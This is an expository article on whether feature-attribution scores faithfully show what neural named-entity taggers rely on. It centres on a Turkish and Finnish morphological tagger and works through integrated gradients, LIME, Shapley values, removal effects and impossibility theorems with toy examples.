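# Do feature-attribution scores show what a neural tagger uses?

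## Neural taggers, their input features and attribution scores

A neural tagger is a neural network that assigns a label to each word or span of words in a sentence. In part-of-speech tagging, the labels are word classes such as noun and verb; in named entity recognition (NER), they mark the names of people, places and organisations. An attribution method takes a single prediction and gives each input feature an attribution score, a number that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to the prediction and in which direction. People often take these scores to show what the tagger relied on. The scores are fairly easy to compute, but it is harder to know whether that interpretation is justified.

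*EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) illustrates a method for explaining taggers with the Turkish sentence "Henüz Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu'nda oynamamıştı", which means that someone had not yet played at the Ali Sami Yen Stadium. A good tagger labels the four words from "Ali" to "Stadyumu'nda" as one location, and several cues in the input could lead to that label. The last word ends in "-nda", a locative ending meaning "at" or "in". The "-u" before the apostrophe is a possessive suffix, common in Turkish names of places and organisations. A dictionary-based program may have marked the words as proper nouns. The word for "stadium" denotes a kind of place, and the verb suits a sports ground. A Turkish speaker could cite any of these as a reason for the label. The tagger may have used one or several of them, or it may simply have learned the name from its training data.

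### From words to labels

The tagger labels each word separately, and a prefix on the label shows where a name starts and stops. In the IOBES scheme, B marks the beginning of a name, I a word inside it, E its end and S a single-word name, while O marks words outside any name. The correct output for the example is O, B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC, E-LOC, O. The positions that belong to one prediction, here the second to the fifth, form a region.

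The Turkish data have three types of entity: persons, locations and organisations. With four prefixes for each type, plus O, every word has 13 possible labels, and a region of four words has 13⁴ = 28,561 possible label sequences. Most of these sequences make no sense, such as one in which an entity starts as a location and ends as a person.

### The joint tagger for Turkish and Finnish

Turkish and Finnish use word endings to express much of what English expresses with separate words. A morphological analyser is a program that lists the possible readings of a word form. Each reading consists of a root followed by morphological tags, which each stand for one grammatical property. For "Moda'da" ("in Moda", a district of Istanbul), it returns Moda+Noun+Prop+A3sg+Pnon+Loc, which marks the word as a noun, a proper name, third person singular, without a possessive ending, and in the locative case.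 Finnish data use the notation of the Universal Dependencies project, with tags such as Number=Sing and Case=Ine (inessive, "in"). Many words have more than one reading. The Turkish word "evlerinde" can mean "in his houses", "in their house" or "in your houses", depending on the context.

One Turkish root yields so many word forms that most of them appear rarely in training data. According to *An Evaluation of Recent Neural Sequence Tagging Models* (2020), this is why Turkish systems have often used disambiguated morphological analyses instead of the words as written. Disambiguation used to require a separate tool. In *Improving Named Entity Recognition by Jointly Learning to Disambiguate Morphological Tags*, Güngör, Üsküdarlı and Güngör (2018) built a tagger that needs only the candidate analyses and selects among them itself. The taggers that the 2020 paper tries to explain have the same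 design, but their vectors have 100 dimensions instead of 10.

The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. It learns one part of the vector for the whole word form and computes the other from the word's letters. A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) then processes these vectors. An LSTM moves through a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state at each step. The bidirectional kind makes one pass from the left and one from the right, so its output $h_i$ at position $i$ carries information from the whole sentence.

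Morphology enters next. For each candidate analysis $j$ of word $i$ the network computes a vector $ma_{ij}$ from the letters of the root and the sequence of tags. It picks the analysis whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector,

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; h_i \cdot ma_{ij},$$

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. In the best version of the tagger three LSTM layers lie on top of one another. The output of the lowest layer chooses the analysis, and the vector of the chosen analysis then joins the output of the highest layer. From this combination the network computes a score $s_{i,y}$ for every label $y$ at position $i$.

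A conditional random field (CRF) makes the final decision. This layer holds a learned table $A$ with a score for each transition from one label to the next, and it rates whole sequences of labels:

$$\text{score}(y) = A_{y_0,y_1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(s_{i,y_i} + A_{y_i,y_{i+1}}\bigr), \qquad P(y \mid X) = \frac{\exp(\text{score}(y))}{Z(X)}$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_{n+1}$ stand for the start and end of the sentence, and $Z(X)$ is the sum of $\exp(\text{score})$ over all possible sequences for the sentence $X$. Training raises the probability of the correct sequence. At test time the tagger outputs the highest-scoring sequence, so evidence in one word can change the label of another. For example, if "Stadyumu'nda" looks strongly like the end of a location, the CRF makes B-LOC a more likely label for "Ali", which on its own looks like a man's first name.

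This tagger receives the locative ending as the tag Loc, as the letters "nda" and, for frequent forms, in the vector of the whole word. Results from an earlier tagger by the same group suggest that the spelling already carries most of the useful information in the tags. In *Morphological Embeddings for Named Entity Recognition in Morphologically Rich Languages* (2017), a Turkish tagger with word vectors alone reached an F1 of 90.96 (F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, at most 100). Adding morphological analyses in the best encoding raised this to 92.79. When the tagger also read the letters of each word, it scored 93.37 without the analyses and 93.59 with the best encoding, while the other three encodings lowered the score.

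The 2018 experiments show a larger gain, from 81.07 for a tagger without morphological analyses to 83.21 for the best joint model, each averaged over ten training runs with very small vectors. The best joint model also has two more LSTM layers than the plain tagger, so morphology may not account for the whole gain. The two joint models with one LSTM layer, like the plain tagger, reached 81.28 and 81.84.

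### Current taggers

Few taggers built today receive morphological tags. Most are built on a transformer, a network in which the vector at each position draws on all other positions, pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Its input consists of subwords, pieces of words that a tokenizer selects largely by frequency. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, gives an example of a good split: "Ankara'ya" ("to Ankara") becomes "Ankara", an apostrophe and "ya", which separates out the dative ending. But standard tokenizers often split stems or blur the boundaries between suffixes. This matters for names because Turkish puts case endings directly on proper nouns, and *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) accordingly describes Turkish entity recognition as sensitive to segmentation. Explicit tags have not been an easy remedy. In a 2024 study by Kaya and Tantuğ,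 cited by Altinok, feeding tags to the model as extra tokens lengthened the input and generally lowered performance.

Altinok reports an F1 of 77 for BERTurk, a widely used Turkish transformer, on WikiNER, a Turkish dataset with 19 entity labels. *TabiBERT* (2025) reports 79.4 for BERTurk on the same data and 76.4 for the newer TabiBERT model. Both models score above 95 on WikiANN, another Turkish dataset. These figures are not comparable with the joint tagger's, which come from a different corpus.

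Large language models depart further from the older design by writing their labels as text. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models to copy a sentence with brackets around its entities. The best one reached 93.85 on the English CoNLL2003 data, against 93.64 for the best conventional tagger in the comparison and 90.91 for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Its lead over the conventional tagger is small and comes from single runs, and on biomedical text the language models trailed by four points. With 113 categories of Japanese clinical terms, *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that every fine-tuned language model of at least 13 billion parameters beat two transformer taggers with a CRF layer, provided it could write enough output. Prompting alone can also work where training data are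 scarce. In *Transfer Learning for Named Entity Recognition of Classical Latin through LLM Prompting* (2026), commercial models tagged Latin text better with a few examples in the prompt than with none.

The older tagger still has one advantage for studying attribution: its morphological tags are separate, named inputs, so an experimenter can delete Loc without changing the others. A subword model has no separate input for locative case, and a score for the piece "nda" mixes the grammatical ending with whatever else those letters signal.

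### Three ways to compute a score

For an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, let $f(x)$ be the tagger's output for one label, such as the probability of "location". An attribution method gives each feature $x_i$ a numerical score $\phi_i$. Most common methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training to a model that was not designed to be interpretable. They differ in what they do to the model to compute the scores.

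Gradient methods ask how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. A plain gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, where the output of a confident model can be almost flat. Integrated gradients therefore add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information", to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

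Words and tags are discrete, so the calculation scores each number in a word's or tag's vector, and the word's or tag's score is the sum. The joint tagger poses an extra difficulty because its choice among analyses is also discrete, and a gradient does not measure how a tag affects that choice.

Removal methods delete or blank out a feature and run the model again. The removal effect of feature $i$ on label $k$ is

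$$\Delta_i = p(k \mid x \text{ without } i) - p(k \mid x),$$

which is negative when the feature supported the label. The procedure needs no access to the inside of the model. It does need a decision about what "without" means, since one can cut a word out, replace it with a neutral symbol or swap in another word, and the results may differ.

Surrogate methods alter the input many times and fit a simple model to the outputs. A row $z$ of ones and zeros records which features each altered input kept, and the simple model is usually linear:

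$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Some attribution methods fit a linear model to the effects of removing features and use its coefficients as the scores. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which removes random sets of features and gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. EXSEQREG, which is based on LIME, fits a ridge regression to the effects of removing one morphological tag at a time.

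Many methods aim for a property known as completeness: the scores sum to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if a word has the proper-noun tag, $x_2$ is 1 if it has the locative tag, and the tagger computes $f = x_1x_2$, so that it outputs "location" only when both are present. For a word with both tags, integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) give each tag ½. With the baseline (1, 0), a proper noun without the locative, they give 0 to the proper-noun tag and 1 to the locative. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this function to show that two methods can disagree without either being wrong,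 because each makes a different comparison.

Single removals are not complete in general. In the toy tagger, removing either tag takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects sum to −2 although the output can fall only by 1. If instead either tag were enough by itself, removing one would change nothing. Both effects would then be zero, wrongly suggesting that the tagger ignores the tags, which are its only evidence.

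Shapley values handle both cases by averaging over all the circumstances in which a feature could be added. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, measured from the output with none. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

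$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket holds what $i$ adds to the set $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. In both toy taggers each tag receives ½. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions together: completeness, equal scores for interchangeable features, a score of zero for a feature that never changes anything, and additivity across games. The price is computation, since 20 features already require about a million values of $v$. KernelSHAP, a surrogate method, reduces the cost by sampling. With a particular weighting of the altered inputs its regression would return the exact Shapley values if it covered all of them. Even the exact values depend on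 how one computes $v(S)$, that is, again on what it means for a feature to be absent.

### What depends on the answer

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists ethics, safety, accountability and scientific understanding among the reasons for explaining language models, and notes that critics often say post-hoc methods give false explanations. Taggers have received comparatively little of this scrutiny. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a thesis on Arabic and English NER, observes that researchers developed most interpretability methods for text classification, where each text gets one label, and that it is unclear how well these methods work for labelling single tokens.

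A correct account of what a tagger uses could reveal shortcuts, which are cues that give the right label on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Güngör and colleagues found that the proper-noun tag has the highest average score for all three Turkish entity types, and concluded that the tagger depends on the analyser to mark proper nouns correctly. If so, the tagger may make mistakes wherever the analyser does not know a name. If the scores are wrong, improving the analyser would mean fixing the wrong component. Language models might similarly rely on memorised names. Zhan and colleagues tested this without attribution scores, by replacing the entity labels in the prompt with arbitrary symbols, and concluded that memorised pairs of entity and label do not explain the models' performance.

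Attribution scores can also be used for debugging. The Turkish corpus behind the joint tagger contains faulty analyses, which cluster on names. Güngör and colleagues (2018) cite "Hillary'nin" ("Hillary's"), a genitive that the corpus lists as a nominative, and suspect that earlier processing mishandled the apostrophe. Turkish writes an apostrophe between a proper noun and its case ending, so this fault affects the words that matter most to an entity tagger. For about 5 per cent of the words, the supposedly correct analysis was not among the analyser's candidates. The researchers repaired the frequent mismatches and dropped the sentences that still contained one. A tagger that learned from any remaining errors could treat case on names as noise, and trustworthy scores would help to expose that.

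Researchers also use attribution scores to support claims about language. Güngör (2021), in *Neural Named Entity Recognition for Morphologically Rich Languages*, credits his taggers' improvements to morphological information, based on ablation studies, which compare models built with and without a component. These studies measure accuracy over a whole test set, so they do not identify which tag mattered for a single entity, such as the stadium. Attribution scores seem to fill that gap. In the 2020 results, the Finnish inessive case, which means "in", ranks first of 89 tags for locations, as a grammarian might expect, but the Turkish locative, which has much the same meaning, ranks 177th of 181.

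## What it means for a tagger to use a feature

The scores could be wrong for Finnish and right for Turkish, even though someone who knows the grammar would expect the opposite. The inessive ranks highest in Finnish, but the tagger may identify places in other ways. The Turkish locative ranks low, possibly because the tagger makes little use of the case tag when it can detect the same ending in the word's letters.

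### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers had often conflated the two.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would go together with correct answers. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An explanation can therefore help users without being faithful, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats helpfulness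 as a third quality, called utility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They reject tests based on the correct labels too, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

A surname in a collection of newsgroup posts shows how far the two qualities can differ. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained networks to sort the posts by topic. The name "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the collection, 11 in posts to the electronics group. In one of these posts, Joel Kolstad asks about measuring distance with radio waves. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back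 through the network to the input words, marked his surname as evidence for electronics. The human annotator did not mark it, since a surname has nothing to do with electronics.

The method made an error if we judge it by plausibility. Poerner and colleagues disagree, because they think an explanation should reflect what the model attends to. They argue that a model trained on these posts has probably learned the name as a sign of electronics. The count of 11 in 13 shows that the name is a useful cue in the data, but not that this network learned it. A more direct check would be to replace the surname and see whether the score for electronics falls.

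Faithfulness also comes in degrees, according to Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out and will differ from the model on some inputs. Much of the research they reviewed consisted of finding such counterexamples. They argue that it would be more useful to know when a method is faithful enough to rely on. A method might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or inputs but not others. In the joint Turkish tagger, for instance, scores might be dependable for words with a single possible analysis and less so for ambiguous words.

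The 2020 paper left open how to measure the degree. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) still found no agreed measure. Researchers typically chose a single test, and the results of different studies were often incompatible.

### Four claims about use

Part of the difficulty is that "the tagger used the locative tag" can mean at least four things, which call for different evidence.

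| Claim | For the tag Loc on "Stadyumu'nda" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is informative | Loc is more common in names of places than in other names | Counts in the labelled corpus |
| The feature is encoded | One can recover Loc from the tagger's internal vectors | A separate classifier that predicts the tag from the vectors |
| The feature affects the output | Without Loc, the tagger would give "location" a different probability | A second run of the tagger without Loc |
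| The feature takes part in the computation | The steps that produced this label drew on Loc | Evidence about the tagger's internal workings |

The first claim is about the language and the corpus, and it can be true of a feature that the tagger ignores. The second is about the tagger, but a tagger can encode information without using it. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a translation model that encodes a sentence's syntax without necessarily using it to translate, and they cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic features that were irrelevant to their task. The joint tagger very likely encodes Loc, since it receives the tag as an input and builds a vector from it.

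*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations in observed data, the next the effects of deliberate changes, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. In the paper's main example, a classifier can predict from a language model's internal vectors whether the model will refuse a request. This shows that the vectors contain information about refusal, but not that they cause it.

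Their paper is mainly about the inside of large language models, where claims about a single case are hard to check. Such claims are easier to check for input features. A trained tagger normally gives the same output for the same sentence, so an experimenter can delete Loc, run the sentence again and observe the difference in that case. Deciding what the difference means is still difficult.

### When either of two cues is enough

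Even in a very small tagger, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a tagger gives the label LOC a probability of 0.9 if a word has a capital letter or a proper-noun tag, and 0.1 if it has neither. "Moda'da" has both, so LOC gets 0.9.

If we remove the tag, the capital letter is still there and the probability stays at 0.9. If we remove the capital and keep the tag, it also stays at 0.9. Each removal effect is therefore 0. If we remove both, the probability falls to 0.1, a loss of 0.8. The Shapley value of the tag averages over the two orders in which the cues could arrive. When the tag comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and when it comes second, it adds nothing:

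$$\phi_{\text{tag}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.9) = 0.4$$

The capital letter also gets 0.4.

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The removal effect is 0 because the output would stay the same if the word lost only its tag. The loss of 0.8 shows that the output depends on the two cues together, but it does not measure the effect of either one alone. The Shapley value of 0.4 divides that 0.8 equally between two cues that play the same role. It does not correspond to any single change, because removing or adding one cue shifts this tagger's probability by 0.8 or not at all. In particular, it does not mean that the probability of LOC would fall to 0.5 without the tag.

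None of the numbers shows whether the tag took part in the computation. A programmer could write this tagger in several ways. One version checks for a capital letter first and looks at the tag only if there is none. Another checks the tag first. A third always looks up both and combines them. All three give the same output for every input, so any score computed from inputs and outputs alone is the same for all three. But for "Moda'da", the first version never looks at the tag. Joshi and colleagues would say the three versions belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished with the available evidence.

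The example also creates a problem for many tests of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg found to assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. A method that correctly reported which version read the tag would therefore fail such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption as part of current practice and leave its merits for others to debate.

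Real taggers learn their rules from training, and when two cues nearly always occur together, chance may decide which one a tagger learns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and put every pair of features in order. This is because, if one training run yields a model that relies more on the capital letter and another yields a model that relies more on the tag, a ranking that reflects each model must change between the runs. For two interchangeable features, the order reverses in half of all pairs of runs. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets tested.

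Their theorem concerns the average importance of features over a dataset and takes each model's attribution values as given. It implies that a ranking from a single training run is weak evidence about what Turkish taggers in general rely on, but not that the scores for one trained tagger are wrong.

### From a high score to a conclusion about use

Suppose Loc receives a high score for the stadium, and someone concludes that the tagger used the locative. This conclusion depends on several premises, each of which can be disputed.

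1. The number is an accurate value of the quantity that the method defines. Many methods only estimate that quantity. Integrated gradients replace an integral with a finite sum, KernelSHAP works from a sample of altered inputs, and a ridge regression deliberately shrinks its coefficients.
2. The tagger's response to altered inputs shows how it treats the original sentence. The objection is that a noun stripped of its case tag may be unlike anything in the training data.
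3. Each feature makes a contribution of its own, independent of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as another common assumption that they do not necessarily endorse. The toy tagger violates it, since what the tag adds depends on whether there is a capital letter. Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where the evidence for a claim lies in a name that appears in both the claim and a source text. A score for each word separately cannot express that match.
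4. The score indicates how the output would change if the feature changed. A single removal effect does this by definition. Other scores may not, and for some of them there is a mathematical argument against relying on it.
5. If removing Loc changes the output, the tagger was using Loc as a sign of the locative. A change does show that the output depends on the tag in some way. But deleting Loc also alters the vector of one candidate analysis, and the joint tagger may then choose another, with a different root and different tags. Any of those could be responsible for the new output.

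A feature can get a low score even though the tagger used it, if another cue replaces it when it is removed, as in the toy tagger.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the mathematical argument against the fourth premise. The argument applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Here the baseline may be a range of inputs, in which case the change is measured from their average output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, each of a single feature, then every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP (Shapley values applied to machine-learning models) have both properties.

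Suppose a model has one numerical feature, with a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The output is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 at the actual value, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 0.8, the difference between the two outputs. Suppose also that the output rises to 1.0 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 0.9 at 1. Increasing the feature between 0.8 and 1 then lowers the output, even though the feature's score is large and positive. The score would also be 0.8 for a model whose output rose all the way from 0.1 to 0.9. The score depends only on the outputs at the two end points, so it doesn't show how the output changes near the actual value.

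The theorem generalises this. Someone wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. They must decide from the attribution scores alone. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ be the set of models with the first behaviour and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ the set with the second, and let $h$ be the probability that the person, having seen the scores $\Phi(f)$, opts for the second. Two quantities measure how good the decision rule is:

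$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f))$$

The symbol inf takes the lowest value over all models in the set, so both quantities describe the worst case. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule, the theorem states that

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit. In this sense, the scores can be no better than random guessing.

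Two assumptions are necessary. First, the feature must be able to take any value in an interval around its current one, and the baseline must give some probability to values in that interval that lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the set of possible models must include models that combine the behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

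A worst-case result doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a very simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and found that under their conditions the score has the wrong sign, on average, between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text, and tested whether the scores showed the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

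The theorem, as stated, does not apply to morphological tags. A tag is either present or absent, whereas the authors assume continuous features and expect the result to extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, which include single removal effects and, in general, the penalised regression in EXSEQREG. It is most relevant to integrated gradients on a tagger's word vectors, whose entries are continuous, although few people want to know what happens when one entry changes slightly.

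A similar problem arises with tags, as three small taggers illustrate. All three give LOC a probability of 0.9 when both cues are present and 0.1 when neither is.

| Rule | LOC with one cue | Shapley value of each cue | Effect of removing one cue of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The cues add up | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both cues are necessary | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

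From the Shapley values alone, nobody could tell which rule the tagger follows or what would happen if a word lost its tag.

Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is why the theorem applies to them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model until one knows it. Their example with ten continuous features takes roughly 20,000 model evaluations. For a tag, finding out whether the label would change without Loc takes only one more run of the tagger, with Loc removed, and no attribution method is necessary.

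### Scores as answers to a stated question

Defenders of attribution methods can accept all this and still hold that the scores are valid answers to the questions that define them. Sarpong and Commey take this position in their survey. They conclude that every method depends on assumptions, and they want authors to report these assumptions, such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be missing, along with the scores.

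Shapley values can depend heavily on how a feature's absence is defined. One of the two main definitions replaces the missing feature with values drawn from elsewhere, regardless of the other features. The other averages the output over the inputs that share the features still present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two definitions agree only if the features are statistically independent, and capital letters and proper-noun tags are far from independent.

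A tagger might look only at capital letters, giving LOC a probability of 0.9 for words with a capital and 0.1 for words without. If one word in four in its corpus has a capital, and exactly the same words have the proper-noun tag, the average output is 0.3. The first definition then gives the capital letter of "Moda'da" a score of 0.6 and the tag a score of 0, because it measures whether the output responds to a feature. The second gives each a score of 0.3, even though the tagger never looks at the tag, because it measures how informative a feature is about the output. Anyone who knows that a word has the tag can predict a high probability for LOC, since the tag goes with a capital letter.

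The defence therefore works only for people who want to know what the method measures. Someone deciding whether to improve a morphological analyser wants to know what the tagger would do with different tags. A score that measures something else is still misleading for that purpose, however carefully its authors have listed their assumptions.

### Agreement and validity

A recent definition builds the question into faithfulness itself. It comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the firm Guide Labs. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the scores predict what the interventions do to the output:

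$$\bigl|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y\bigr| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for the output $y$, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change expected from the attribution scores alone. Comparing them is valid only if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. If the interventions hide words, for instance, the model must have seen sentences with hidden words during training.

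The tolerance provides the degrees of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. We can calculate it for the toy tagger in which either cue is enough, using probabilities instead of raw scores and adding the two cues' attribution scores when both cues are removed. If the interventions remove only one cue at a time, the removal effects are exact and the Shapley values are off by 0.4. If the only intervention removes both cues, the Shapley values are exact and the removal effects are off by 0.8. No pair of scores is exact for all three removals. The best pair assigns each cue a loss of about 0.27 and is off by about 0.27 for every removal. Which scores are most faithful therefore depends on the list of interventions, so a claim of faithfulness is incomplete without one.

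Validity is the harder condition for existing taggers. Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee it, because they create inputs that the model was not trained to handle. They solve this by hiding words at random during training, so that the model learns to handle missing words. One could do the same with morphological tags, but this would produce a new tagger, whose scores would not necessarily explain the old one. The validity condition also excludes some behaviour that matters in practice. For example, a morphological analyser may leave out a tag for an unfamiliar name, even if the tagger was not trained to handle missing tags.

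The authors have a stake in the definition, since they use it to present a language model they designed to satisfy it. They also define an input word's score as the change in output when a mask replaces that word, so the score must agree with the effect of that replacement. Agreement is informative only for changes that were not used to compute the scores, such as removing two words at once.

Even perfect agreement would not show what happened inside the tagger, because versions that check the cues in a different order respond identically to every change of input. Madsen and colleagues address this with a stricter definition for models they call inherently interpretable. It adds a condition called nativeness, which requires the scored features to be part of the computation that produces the output. Another condition is that the human description of a feature must be accurate. In their example,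 an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The score may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label describes only part of what changed. The label "locative" could be inaccurate in the same way if a tagger has learned from Loc only that the word is a noun with an ending.

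## Which decision of the tagger a score explains

To compute an attribution score, we first have to choose which output it explains. A text classifier leaves little choice, because it makes one decision per text. A tagger makes a decision for every word, and in a tagger with a CRF these decisions depend on one another. A score for Loc in the stadium sentence could therefore refer to several different probabilities, and Loc may matter a great deal for one and not at all for another.

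### Four possible targets

A score can explain the label of a single token, such as the probability that "Stadyumu'nda" is the end of a location. It can also explain the type of a given span, such as the probability that the four words are a location, assuming they form one name. For the span's boundaries, it explains the probability that exactly these four words form a name of any type. Finally, a score can explain the probability of the whole label sequence.

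The difference is easy to see in the stadium sentence, because Turkish allows a second reading in which "Ali" is a player who had not yet appeared at a ground called Sami Yen Stadium. Suppose a tagger divides its probability among four readings, and we remove either a tag on "Ali" or the tag Loc on the last word.

| Reading | Original sentence | Without a tag on "Ali" | Without Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
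| All four words are one location | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All four words are one organisation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Ali" is a person, the other three words a location | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| "Ali Sami Yen" is a person, the last word is outside any name | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last word ends a location in two of these readings, so the probability of E-LOC is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. The four words form a single name with probability 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. If they do, the probability that the name is a location is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. The same calculations for the altered sentences give the removal effects.

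| Target | Original probability | Effect of removing the tag on "Ali" | Effect of removing Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the last word (E-LOC) | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Type of the four-word span (location) | 0.86 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Boundaries of the span | 0.70 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Whole label sequence | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

In this example, the tag on "Ali" helps determine where the name starts but doesn't affect its type, while the reverse is true of Loc. Without the tag on "Ali", the tagger outputs a different reading of the sentence, but someone who looked only at the scores for the type would conclude that the tagger doesn't use that tag.

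The whole sequence responds to both tags, but a score for it would combine the evidence for every name in the sentence with the evidence that every other word is outside a name. Sentences often contain more than one name. For example, Güngör and colleagues use a Finnish sentence about Jeff Barr, the chief evangelist of Amazon Web Services, that names both a person and a product. When Younes studies a tagger's internal vectors, he separates boundaries from types by comparing clusters of the vectors with the boundary labels, the entity types and the two combined.

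### Explaining one token at a time

The simplest way to apply an existing method to a tagger is to treat each token as a separate classification. *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network* (2017), an early study of context in NER, measured the effect of erasing words from the sentence. In a 2018 thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Villarroya adapted LIME to entity taggers. According to Güngör and colleagues, this version scores each word but ignores finer word features, such as part-of-speech tags. They consider its main weakness to be that it works only for the labels of individual tokens, even though the labels within a name depend on each other.

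*xDBTagger* (Usta, Karakayali and Ulusoy, 2022) describes a similar use of LIME in more detail. The system translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A tagger first assigns each word to a part of the database, such as a table or a column, or labels it O if it is irrelevant. In the question "Who is the director of the series House of Cards produced by Netflix?", the tagger gives "House", "of" and "Cards" each the label for television series titles.

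LIME requires a single output for each text, so the researchers built a wrapper that selects the output for one word at a time. LIME then scores how much each word of the question contributes to the selected label. For "House", the word "series" had the largest positive score, marginally ahead of the others. For "Netflix", the word "Netflix" itself had the largest. Both results are plausible, and they show that a token's label can depend on evidence elsewhere in the sentence.

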